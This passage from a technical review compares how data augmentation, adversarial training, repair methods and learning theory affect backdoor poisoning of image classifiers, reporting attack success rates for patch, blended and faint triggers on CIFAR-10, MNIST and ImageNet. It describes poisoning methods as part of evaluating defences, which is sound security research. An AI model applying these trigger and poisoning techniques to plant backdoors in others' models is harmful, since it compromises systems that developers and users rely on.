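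CutMix lost its advantage when the attack used no patch. Gradient matching is a form of poisoning that slightly changes training images so that the finished model misclassifies one chosen test image. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor attack. In the 2020 experiments, it succeeded in 90% of runs with ordinary training, 75% with CutMix, 45% with mixup and 5% with mixup of four images at a time. The changes cover each whole poisoned image, so pasting in a rectangle removes only some of them.

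Borgnia and colleagues then let the attacker prepare the poison on a model trained with the same augmentation. The attack's success rate against four-image mixup rose from 5% to 55%, so most of mixup's apparent protection depended on the attacker not expecting it. Neither paper reports a similar test for patch backdoors. An attacker who expects CutMix could repeat the patch in several places or spread the trigger over the whole image, and these results don't show how well CutMix would work against such triggers.

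DP-InstaHide blends images with mixup, then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. Although the paper's title mentions backdoor attacks, its experiments with the added noise cover only gradient matching. Enough noise, combined with training on the worst of several altered copies, stopped that attack completely. The paper's evidence on triggers comes from mixup and CutMix without the noise.

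### Random noise and random distortion

Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so training on noisy images is closer to what a developer might do to improve a corruption score. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of training on a Blended backdoor in CIFAR-10, with a faint Hello Kitty pattern in 5% of the training images. They also tested random spatial changes, which move pixels instead of changing their values, on a backdoor with a 3×3 checkerboard patch. In the table, σ is the strength of the random change, but equal values of σ are not equally severe for noise and spatial changes.

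| σ | Blended trigger, Gaussian noise: clean accuracy | Attack success | Patch trigger, spatial changes: clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.50% | 98.47% | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| 0.05 | 91.70% | 88.82% | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| 0.10 | 86.92% | 56.86% | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| 0.15 | 83.28% | 23.38% | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| 0.20 | 79.38% | 12.53% | 63.92% | 14.23% |

Random changes weaken both backdoors but also substantially reduce clean accuracy. The lightest noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, and the Blended attack still worked on almost nine images in ten. Noise at σ = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, and the attack still worked more than half the time. At σ = 0.2, accuracy fell by 15.1 points, and 12.53% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. A model with 79.38% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the classes would assign only about 2.3%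 of them to the target by mistake, so some of the backdoor probably survived.

Results for the patch followed a similar pattern up to σ = 0.15. Between σ = 0.15 and σ = 0.2, clean accuracy fell by more than 16 points while attack success rose from 9.89% to 14.23%. Part of this rise could come from the larger number of ordinary errors, some of which assign images to the target class by chance. At σ = 0.2, the augmentation damaged the model without giving any further protection against the backdoor.

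Gao and colleagues used random cropping and horizontal flipping throughout, as most people do when training on CIFAR-10, so even the models in the first row had some augmentation. Both attacks still succeeded against those models almost every time. The patch was also much more effective than the one in the 2020 and 2021 experiments, although Gao and colleagues put it on only 0.5% of the training images and left the labels correct. One possible reason is that the 2021 experiment put the patch in a different place in each image, which makes it harder to learn.

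Gao and colleagues ran these tests as controls for adversarial training, which reduced attack success to below 5% at similar clean accuracy. They did not test noise against the patch trigger or spatial changes against the Blended trigger, so the table can't show how much each method's effect depended on pairing it with a suitable trigger.

These experiments did not measure corruption robustness either. Other experiments have shown that training with noise can greatly improve accuracy on the same kind of noise, sometimes with little benefit for anything else. A model trained with light noise might therefore do better on the noise images in CIFAR-10-C and still give the attacker's label to 89% of triggered images. Both explanations would be true of such a model, because it would be more robust to noise and still have a working backdoor.

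### DeepSweep: repairing a model with transformed images

In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) applied augmentation after the backdoor was in place. The defender first fine-tunes the infected model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 clean images altered by six transformations, which is meant to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Once the model is in use, the defender also applies three of the six transformations to every incoming image before classifying it, to try to disrupt the trigger itself.

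Qiu and colleagues chose six image transformations from a library of 71 that included noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, compression, rain, snow and fog. They tried each one on test images for three backdoored models, discarded any that reduced clean accuracy below 70%, and ranked the rest by average attack success. The top six were three geometric distortions and three versions of a median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

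Most of the functions that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions did not make the list because they reduced accuracy too much or left the triggers working more often. Even the best function, a random combination of shifting, rotating and scaling, only reduced average attack success from 98.8% to 58.3% when used alone.

The table compares the two steps on the three attacks used in the search. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

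| Defence | Nearly invisible pattern | Small corner pattern | Watermark over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% / 98.5% | 89.5% / 99.0% | 96.0% / 100% |
| Transforming test images only | 61.0% / 42.0% | 64.5% / 13.5% | 40.0% / 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.5% / 39.0% | 80.0% / 11.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Both steps | 81.0% / 18.0% | 82.5% / 8.0% | 91.0% / 1.0% |

Applying all six transformations to the test images without first fine-tuning the model greatly reduced clean accuracy, because the model had not learned to recognise such distorted images. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy and also provided much of the protection against the backdoors.

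Fine-tuning alone did not work against every trigger. On a face-recognition model, it completely disabled the watermark, but an attack using a square in the corner of the image still succeeded 100% of the time. Adding the transformations at test time reduced the square's success rate to 1.5%. Both attacks used the same dataset and network, so the difference comes from the attack. A developer who had tested only the watermark would have concluded that fine-tuning was enough.

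Over eight attacks, the full method reduced average attack success from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. Qiu and colleagues chose the transformations without using five of these attacks, though those five used broadly similar kinds of trigger. They measured each rate on only 200 images and excluded triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as glasses. That would exclude the physical objects that Wenger and colleagues used.

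DeepSweep also needs 10,000 images that the defender knows to be clean, a fifth of the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Further training on clean images can weaken a backdoor by itself. The comparison of strategies does not include fine-tuning on the same images without the transformations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from augmentation. The defender must also be able to trust the transformations, because a tampered augmentation pipeline can plant a backdoor.

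### Why the result depends on the trigger

Augmentation can weaken a backdoor by destroying the trigger in some of the poisoned images, which leaves the network fewer examples to learn it from. If 10% of the training images are poisoned and an augmentation makes the trigger unrecognisable in nine out of ten of them, the effective poisoning rate falls to 1%. That may still be enough to implant the backdoor, because some attacks, such as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger, need very few poisoned examples.

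Augmentation can also separate the trigger from the label, as CutMix does when it covers the patch on a truck or moves the patch to a deer. This can work even if many patches survive intact, because the patch no longer reliably predicts the label.

Augmentation might strengthen a backdoor if the trigger stays recognisable after every change and always comes with the target label, because the network then learns to respond to all the altered versions. This may be one reason Wenger and colleagues' bandana trigger was so hard to disable.

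A backdoor can survive self-supervised learning, even though this training consists largely of augmentation. In methods such as MoCo, a network learns from unlabelled images by giving similar internal features to two altered copies of the same picture, and the developer later trains a classifier on those features. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports results for an attack that added a patch to 0.5% of the images in a 100-class part of ImageNet, which is about half of the target class if the classes are equally large.

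Without a defence, the trigger worked on an average of 38.8% of test images, ranging from 9.3% when the target was "pickup truck" to 63.9% when it was "rottweiler". The backdoor might have been stronger without augmentation, but these methods depend on it, so there was no unaugmented version for comparison. Qian and colleagues mention an attack that puts its trigger in the image's frequency pattern specifically to withstand augmentation.

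None of the experiments described here used AugMix or PixMix to train a model, and none reported both accuracy on a corruption benchmark and attack success. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether the methods that most improve corruption scores also prevent backdoors.

AugMix may not stop a patch trigger, because the network still trains on each original image with its label, including poisoned images with the trigger intact. AugMix also rewards consistent predictions across altered versions of the same image, which could teach the network to give the attacker's label even when the patch is shifted, rotated or faint. And because it never combines images from different classes, it can't put the patch on an image from another class, as CutMix does.

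PixMix keeps the original label too, but the fractals it mixes in can obscure parts of the image. They might hide a faint trigger that covers the whole image, much as strong Gaussian noise did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A high-contrast patch would probably be harder to hide.

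## Experiments with adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training also alters the training images, but it computes each change using the network's current weights instead of drawing it at random. Researchers disagree about how this affects backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu (*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, 2020) found that adversarial training made networks much easier to backdoor. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, 2021) adapted it to poisoned data and reported strong protection against several attacks. Gao and colleagues considered that protection unsatisfactory, ran a wider range of tests, and concluded that the outcome depends on the trigger and on the kind of change made to the training images.

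All of this work concerns worst-case robustness, which corruption benchmarks do not measure. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training only slightly lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C. None of the three main studies below reports accuracy on corrupted images, but all three compare training on the same poisoned data with and without a robustness method, a comparison that is missing for AugMix and PixMix.

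### Searching for the worst case in poisoned data

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over x'ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) of L(f_θ(x'ᵢ), yᵢ)

B(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of image xᵢ that the training allows. Usually it contains every image that differs from xᵢ by at most ε at each pixel. At each step, projected gradient descent searches this set for a version with a high loss, and the training then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on that version. The label yᵢ comes unchanged from the training set, so if an attacker has labelled an image of a frog with the trigger as "bird", adversarial training pushes the network to predict "bird" for that image and for the altered versions in B(xᵢ).

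How well adversarial training resists a backdoor depends largely on whether its search can add or remove the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a faint X to some handwritten 7s, changing no pixel by more than ε, and labels them 0. For every clean 7, the set B then includes the same 7 with the X on it, so adversarial training teaches the network to classify that image as a 7. Training on the poisoned images pushes the network toward 0 instead, but the clean 7s outnumber them.

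With the usual budget of ε = 8/255, the search for the worst change can narrow the gap between a black pixel and a white one only from 255 steps to 239, so a black-and-white patch stays plainly visible. The same search can spoil much of the fine detail that a network would otherwise use to recognise a bird. If the patch appears on real birds with correct labels, it may be one of the few features that still predict "bird" after the worst change. Adversarial training may therefore help the attacker by making poisoned birds hard to recognise, which Turner and colleagues did deliberately.

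### A weak attack that became strong

Weng and colleagues put a patch of this kind in the bottom-right corner of training images from the target class and left the labels correct. The patch measured 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet, and the poisoning rate was 5%. During adversarial training, each pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by at most 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

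| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

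The most striking result was on ImageNet, where the patch hardly worked against the ordinary network but worked on about two images in three after adversarial training.

Weng and colleagues then varied the attack. These are their attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Variation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of a single pixel | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| Patch on 1% of the training images | 15.2% | 88.9% |
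| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% |
| Watermark | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Region with its blue channel set to zero | 33.5% | 72.4% |

The attack success rate rose every time, and also when Weng and colleagues doubled the width of the network, measured the size of the adversarial change differently, or replaced the repeated search with a single step. The single-step version had a smaller effect on ImageNet, where it raised the rate to 18.8%.

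Another experiment used interval bound propagation, a training method that yields a proof that small input changes cannot alter certain predictions. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, it raised attack success from 81.8% to 100% while clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 50.8%, which shows that a network can fully learn a trigger even when it classifies clean images poorly.

They attribute this to adversarially trained networks relying more on strong, visible features, such as triggers. They support this explanation with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. In their ImageNet example, the adversarially trained network's map more closely follows the shapes a person would notice.

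Some of their results don't fit this explanation neatly. The blue-channel trigger is hard to see, yet adversarial training strengthened it too. Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial training, raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6% and left accuracy under adversarial attack at zero. So a change that doesn't make the network adversarially robust can also strengthen this backdoor.

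NeurIPS, which accepted the paper in 2020, published the reviews. One reviewer found the explanation too weak because it rested on an image example. Another accepted that the effect was real but pointed out that 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, not a very realistic amount of poison. The same reviewer asked how a dirty-label attack would fare under adversarial training, a question the paper does not answer.

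The NeurIPS meta-review questioned whether the results should be described as a general trade-off. It recommended the narrower claim that robust models use different features and so learn triggers more readily when the triggers appear on correctly labelled images. This fits the evidence better, since Weng and colleagues never adversarially trained a network on mislabelled poisoned data.

### Changing pixel values or moving pixels

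Gao and colleagues suspected that the earlier work had tested too few kinds of adversarial training. They varied the limit on changes to pixel values from 4 to 16 steps. They also tried spatial adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful way to move pixels instead of changing their values. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. The patch was on 0.5% of the training images, which kept their correct labels, and the Blended pattern was on 5%, which had the attacker's label.

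| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | pixel values, up to 12 steps | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | pixel values, up to 16 steps | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Patch | pixel positions | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended | ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | pixel values, up to 4 steps | 87.17% | 4.56% |

For the patch, attack success rose with the budget up to 12 steps and then collapsed. Gao and colleagues interpret the rise as consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding, and the collapse as showing that the finding was incomplete. But the rise appears only when adversarially trained networks are compared with each other. The ordinary network already had an attack success rate of 100%, so adversarial training could not have strengthened this backdoor.

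The collapse also conflicts with a result in Weng and colleagues' supplement, where a CIFAR-10 network trained with a limit of 16 steps still had an attack success rate of 100%, at 62.8% clean accuracy. The obvious difference is the amount of poison, which was ten times higher in that experiment. But this may not fully explain the conflict, because the network trained with interval bound propagation learned its patch perfectly from 0.5% poisoning. The studies also used different networks and patch patterns. Even at 16 steps, a gap of 223 remains between black and white, so the search did not simply erase the checkerboard.

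Spatial training disabled the patch with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch too much for the network to learn it as a fixed pattern. Moving pixels at random was much less effective at similar clean accuracy. The worst-case search probably concentrates on whatever the network relies on, which would include the patch once the network starts to use it.

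Spatial training reduced the Blended trigger's attack success only to about 80%, presumably because a cartoon spread faintly over the whole picture remains recognisable when its pixels shift a little. Training with changes to pixel values worked well. Changes of up to four steps per pixel were enough, although the trigger can change a pixel by up to about 25, so the training can work even when the search cannot remove a trigger completely.

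In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues repeated the tests with other triggers and amounts of poison. A limit of 8 steps nearly removed the Blended backdoor at blend ratios up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2. When patched images were mislabelled, a stronger spatial setting worked at most poisoning rates but not at 10%. Mixup and CutMix weakened the patch when the labels were correct but did poorly when they were wrong, so the favourable CutMix results described earlier may apply only to clean-label attacks.

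### Combining the two

Because a developer does not know which trigger an attacker has chosen, Gao and colleagues combined both searches, first moving an image's pixels and then changing their values by up to 2 steps. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, including three patches, two Blended patterns and WaNet.

Adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, and average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. Ordinary errors alone would produce an attack success rate of about 2.0%, so 2.44% is close to the lowest rate one could expect. The most successful attack, a Blended pattern of random pixels, succeeded 5.48% of the time.

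Whether this justifies losing almost 13 points of accuracy depends on the alternatives. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished model, averaged 7.77% attack success at 88.20% accuracy, but it needs clean images. Anti-backdoor learning, which also works during training, needs no clean images, but its attack success averaged 61.16% and ranged from 0% to 98.83% depending on the attack. The combination reduced clean accuracy by more on CIFAR-100, from 75.89% to 56.18%, and the random Blended pattern still worked on 22.88% of images.

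The journal version allowed larger adversarial changes and mixed in some random change to recover a little accuracy. Most attack success rates were below 10%. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the patch backdoor became much weaker but did not disappear.

Gao and colleagues also tried to break the defence with poison optimised against adversarial training. The attack succeeded on less than 3% of images when the network trained with a limit of 8 steps. This result is only mildly reassuring because the attack was not very strong even against ordinary training, where it reached at most 48.68%. Gao and colleagues attribute its failure to the difficulty of the optimisation. They ran the attack against training on pixel values alone, not against the combined method.

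### A trigger that fits inside the budget

In an appendix to the mostly theoretical *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) tested a fainter trigger than a black-and-white patch on MNIST. They drew an X in the top left corner of some digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and gave those digits the target label. They then trained a small network either normally or adversarially, with the adversarial perturbations also limited to 0.3. The results below are for the target label 0.

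| Share of training images poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Training error under attack, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

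With ordinary training, the model learned the backdoor completely from 5% poison, but with adversarial training, attack success never exceeded 5% for this target label. Manoj and Blum repeated the experiment with each of the other digits as the target, and the highest rate was 6%, for the digit 9 at 30% poison.

The training errors suggest why. With no poison, the adversarially trained network got 2% of its training images wrong. With 5%, 15% and 20% of the images poisoned, the error was higher by exactly 5, 15 and 20 percentage points. This would happen if the network gave nearly every poisoned digit its true label, which counts as an error because the training set labels it differently. The network should behave this way when the search can add the X to any clean digit, because the clean images then conflict with the poisoned ones.

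Manoj and Blum suggest using the error under attack as a warning. This error rose from 9% to 41% as the poison increased, so a developer who expected about 9% could reject the data. At 5% poison, the error was only four points above normal, which would be easy to miss without knowing the normal value. However, the network trained at that level was safe.

This was a small experiment. Each network trained for only two passes through the data, and MNIST is one of the few datasets on which adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on clean images.

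### Where the three studies differ

| | Weng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ten ImageNet classes | MNIST |
| Labels on poisoned images | correct | correct or wrong, depending on the test | wrong |
| Main trigger | small patch | small patch, or a faint pattern over the whole image | faint X |
| Poisoning rate in the main tests | 5% | 0.5% for the patch, 5% for Blended | 5% to 30% |
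| Changes allowed in training | pixel values, 8/255 (0.3 on MNIST) | pixel values, 4/255 to 16/255, or pixel positions | pixel values, 0.3 |
| Attack success, ordinary training | 3.9% to 64.1% | 98% to 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 65.4% to 99.9% | close to 0% to 100% | 0% to 6% |

The dataset alone cannot explain the conflicting results. Both studies used MNIST and the same limit of 0.3, yet adversarial training raised attack success to 67.2% in Weng et al. and held it near zero in Manoj and Blum. The studies differed in their labels and in trigger strength, since a patch that replaces pixels can change them by much more than 0.3. No experiment in these papers changes only one of these factors, so their effects are hard to separate.

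The size of the trigger relative to the perturbation budget probably matters most for Manoj and Blum's result, because their adversarial training could include the trigger itself. The labels probably matter more for the rise in attack success that Weng and colleagues found. A clean-label patch is usually weak under ordinary training, so adversarial training has room to make it more effective, while mislabelled poison usually works almost perfectly already.

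The starting rates in the table matter because Gao and colleagues mostly studied backdoors that already worked on nearly every image, where adversarial training could only leave the rate unchanged or lower it. On their ten ImageNet classes, a patch added to correctly labelled images worked less than 20% of the time under ordinary training, so they switched to mislabelled images. That is understandable in a test of a defence, but it excluded the kind of case in which Weng and colleagues had seen attack success rise from 3.9% to 65.4%. The results from Gao and colleagues therefore don't refute the earlier finding, since adversarial training can remove strong backdoors of some types and still strengthen weak ones of another type.

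Seemingly similar patches also differed greatly in effectiveness under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' patch worked on every image at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, while Weng and colleagues' patch worked on 15.2% of images at a rate of 1%. Both patches were 3×3 pixels, and the poisoned images kept their correct labels. The pattern, the network or the training settings must account for the gap, and any of these could also change the effect of adversarial training.

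More recent work adds other cases without directly repeating the three experiments. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did not reduce the success rate of one trigger, a special type of adversarial perturbation, in any of three network designs. Gao and colleagues' success against faint whole-image patterns therefore does not extend to all such patterns.

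*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) studies backdoors in which an unfamiliar kind of picture, rather than an added mark, triggers the attacker's chosen class. Its experiments include adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with limits of 4 and 8 steps. The paper reports attack success close to ordinary accuracy for its poisoned models as a whole. Small changes to a picture are unlikely to remove the trigger, because the trigger is the picture's content.

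### Adversarial examples that resemble triggered images

Adversarial training may be more useful for repairing a backdoored network than for preventing the backdoor. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) altered 10,000 images to make a backdoored CIFAR-10 network misclassify them, without aiming for any particular wrong label. The network gave most of these images the backdoor's target label, whereas a network without a backdoor spread its wrong answers almost evenly over the classes. The altered images also produced features in the backdoored network similar to those of images containing the trigger.

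A likely reason is that the backdoor gives the search a short route to a wrong answer. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) measured how often an attack aimed at the target label could reach it. In four sets of results for backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the attack succeeded 64% to almost 100% of the time with a limit of 16 steps, and 11% to 92% of the time with a limit of 8. High rates in a targeted attack are weak evidence of a backdoor by themselves, because Engstrom and colleagues' attack almost always reached its chosen label on an unpoisoned network. The untargeted test by Niu and colleagues is stronger evidence because its search was not directed towards the backdoor's class.

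Starting from a triggered image has the reverse effect. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks on triggered images often restored the original class but needed substantially more steps than attacks on clean images. Its own experiments allow 15 steps for triggered images and 5 for clean ones. The need for more steps agrees with Grosse and colleagues' finding that a working trigger makes a prediction unusually stable.

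Niu and colleagues repair a backdoored network by computing adversarial examples for it and fine-tuning it on them with the labels of the original images. Because these examples activate much the same features as the trigger, the effect is similar to training the network on triggered images with many different labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. As the backdoor fades, the procedure becomes normal adversarial training.

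Adversarial examples are imperfect substitutes for triggered images. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes several repair methods that tailor the search for adversarial examples to find better substitutes. One method looks for changes that make the original network and the partly repaired one give the same wrong answer, because shared errors of this kind are more typical of triggers than of ordinary adversarial examples.

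Weng and colleagues also found that adversarial training made backdoored networks easier to repair. They reconstructed the trigger with Neural Cleanse, then fine-tuned the network on randomly labeled images carrying the reconstructed trigger. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. On ImageNet, attack success fell from 49.7% to 4.0% with adversarial training and from 96.3% to 39.8% without it. The reconstructed watermark looked more like the real one when it came from an adversarially trained network.

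The comparison is flawed because the adversarially trained networks had learned from correctly labelled poison and the ordinary ones from mislabelled poison. Either the training method or the labelling could have made the backdoor easier to remove. When the trigger was a simple patch, the repair worked well on both kinds of network.

Weng and colleagues' tests of two methods that filter the training data have the same flaw but gave the opposite result. One of the methods, spectral signatures, looks for outliers among a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, when the attack was clean-label and the network was adversarially trained, it did about as well as removing images at random. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 50.1% of the images it removed from the target class were poisoned, compared with 50% of all images in that class. The corresponding figures were 10.6% and 10% at a poisoning rate of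 1%, and 5.2% and 5% at a rate of 0.5%.

Niu and colleagues write that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors if the training data is poisoned, although their own repair method is a form of adversarial training. These positions are compatible because the two procedures use different labels. Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data teaches the network to keep predicting the attacker's labels even under worst-case perturbations. A repair uses labels from a separate set of images that is mostly or entirely clean, so when the search for perturbations finds one that resembles the trigger, the network learns to ignore it.

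## What theory and formal guarantees establish

A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of triggers, including ones that nobody thought to test in experiments, but only under stated assumptions. Manoj and Blum examine theoretically when a learning problem allows a backdoor. Other researchers have built certified defences, training methods with a proof that poison below a certain size or amount cannot change a prediction.

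### Room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum study classification with two labels, +1 and −1. The learner searches a family of classifiers H, which contains a classifier h* that is always right. The attacker picks a trigger that leaves an image's true label unchanged, adds it to random images from one class, and labels them as the other class. The attack succeeds if training produces a classifier that is accurate on clean images but gives the attacker's label to nearly all triggered ones.

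For this to happen, H must contain a classifier that agrees with h* on ordinary images and disagrees with it on triggered ones. Memorization capacity measures how much room H has for such disagreements. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, that the family can label freely. For every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, some classifier ĥ in H must satisfy

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and P[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1

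The probability is measured over ordinary images, so the sets can contain only inputs that practically never occur, such as stop signs with a particular yellow square. The capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points a family can label in every possible way.

A successful attack exists if the capacity, counting only sets of triggered images, is at least 1, and no attack of this kind can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of poisoned images the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean images. The poisoning rate can therefore be very small in a large dataset, as it was for Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger.

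### A trigger in an unused direction

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Suppose images have d pixels but ordinary images vary in only s independent directions, with s smaller than d. The attacker can then choose a trigger η at right angles to every ordinary image. If w holds the true classifier's weights, a backdoored classifier can use

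ŵ = w + t · (2R / ‖η‖²) · η

where t is the target label and R is the largest score, ignoring its sign, that w gives to a clean training image. The extra term contributes nothing on clean images. On a triggered image it adds 2R in the direction of the target label, which outweighs the original score.

In an invented example, each image has three pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the third pixel is always black, like a corner pixel in an image of a handwritten digit. The true weights are (1, −1, 0). The trigger sets the third pixel to 0.5, and the target label is −1. R is 0.6 and ‖η‖² is 0.25, so the backdoored weights are (1, −1, −2.4).

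| Image | Correct label | Score, clean model | Score, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), with trigger | +1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The two models give identical scores on clean images, so no test on clean images can tell them apart. Manoj and Blum prove that the memorization capacity in the linear case is at least d − s, the number of unused directions. When there are enough unused directions, a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

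If the data instead fill a solid convex region, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has zero capacity, because any change to its boundary would misclassify some ordinary images. More flexible families can have spare capacity even then. For example, suppose classifiers on a number line can switch labels up to five times, but the true classifier switches only once. Storing a wrong label at a single point takes two switches, so the family can store wrong labels at two or more points, where ordinary data will almost never land.

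### Perfect corruption robustness with a working backdoor

The three-pixel models also show why a corruption benchmark cannot rule out a backdoor. Suppose a benchmark has three corruptions: one halves every pixel value, one raises every value by 0.1, and one adds random noise of at most 0.1 to each pixel.

Halving the values halves the scores to 0.3 and −0.3 in both models. Brightening leaves the clean model's scores unchanged and lowers the backdoored model's to 0.36 and −0.84. Noise can move the clean model's scores by at most 0.2 and the backdoored model's by at most 0.44. None of these changes flips a label. Both models therefore have 100% clean accuracy and 100% corruption robustness, although the attack success rate is 0% for the clean model and 100% for the backdoored one. Brightening and noise alter the trigger pixel too little to activate the backdoor.

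For any classifier f and any fixed benchmark, there is a backdoored classifier g that gives the attacker's label to every image containing the trigger and copies f on all others. If a share q of the benchmark's images contain the trigger, the accuracies of f and g on the benchmark differ by at most q. For a specific trigger pattern, q is practically zero. High average accuracy over a fixed set of corruptions therefore places no limit on the attack success rate of a trigger outside that set.

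A backdoor can also be hidden from much more thorough tests. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a malicious trainer plants a backdoor using digital signatures, a cryptographic tool for proving who sent a message. No observer with realistic computing power can tell the resulting model from the original. Running a corruption benchmark takes little computing power, so the two models' scores should be practically the same. This attacker controls the whole training process, which gives them much more power than secretly adding images to a dataset would. Głuch and colleagues also note that randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise to the model's inputs, may accidentally remove such backdoors even though they can't be detected.

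### Assumptions that would make robustness carry over

A good average score on a corruption benchmark does not guarantee resistance to a backdoor, even if the benchmark includes the trigger, because one operation barely affects the average. Low error on the triggered images would guarantee it, as would worst-case robustness over a range of changes that includes the trigger.

In the three-pixel example, the smallest change that can alter how a clean image is classified has a straight-line distance of 0.42 for the clean model and 0.22 for the backdoored one. A worst-case test therefore separates two models that the benchmark could not. But the trigger has size 0.5, and neither model withstands every change that large. Passing a worst-case test at that size is sufficient to rule out the trigger but not necessary, because the clean model fails the test despite having no backdoor.

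Manoj and Blum prove a related result for linear classifiers that must give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A trigger must move the score to the other side, a change of at least 2, so the length of the weight vector must be at least 2 divided by the trigger's size. In the example, this is 2 / 0.5 = 4, while the clean images alone need a length of only about 2.4. A learner that limits the weights to that shorter length cannot fit the poisoned data, and the failure is a warning. Setting this limit requires knowing the margin, the distance between the clean images and the boundary. The theorem covers triggers no larger than the margin, but the inequality in its proof holds for triggers up to almost twice that size, including the one in the example.

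Training on a few random corruptions makes a network's output steadier under those corruptions, but it doesn't limit how sharply the output can change in general. The output may still change sharply in the direction of the trigger.

### When adversarial training reveals poisoned data

Manoj and Blum also analyse an idealised form of adversarial training, in which the defender has a list F of all the triggers that the attacker might use. The robust loss of a classifier h on a training set S is the share of images for which at least one of these triggers, or no trigger at all, produces a wrong label:

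L(h, S) = average over (x, y) in S of max over T in F of 1[h(T(x)) ≠ y]

The defender finds the classifier with the lowest robust loss, accepts it if the loss is below a small threshold, and otherwise rejects the data as poisoned. With enough clean data, this procedure will probably either produce a classifier that resists the backdoor or correctly reject the data.

The proof relies on the same conflict between clean and poisoned images that probably explains the MNIST results with the faint X. When many images are poisoned, no classifier can have a low robust loss on both kinds. The theorem is consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training strengthened a patch, because their search could not add the patch to clean images and their poisoned images had correct labels.

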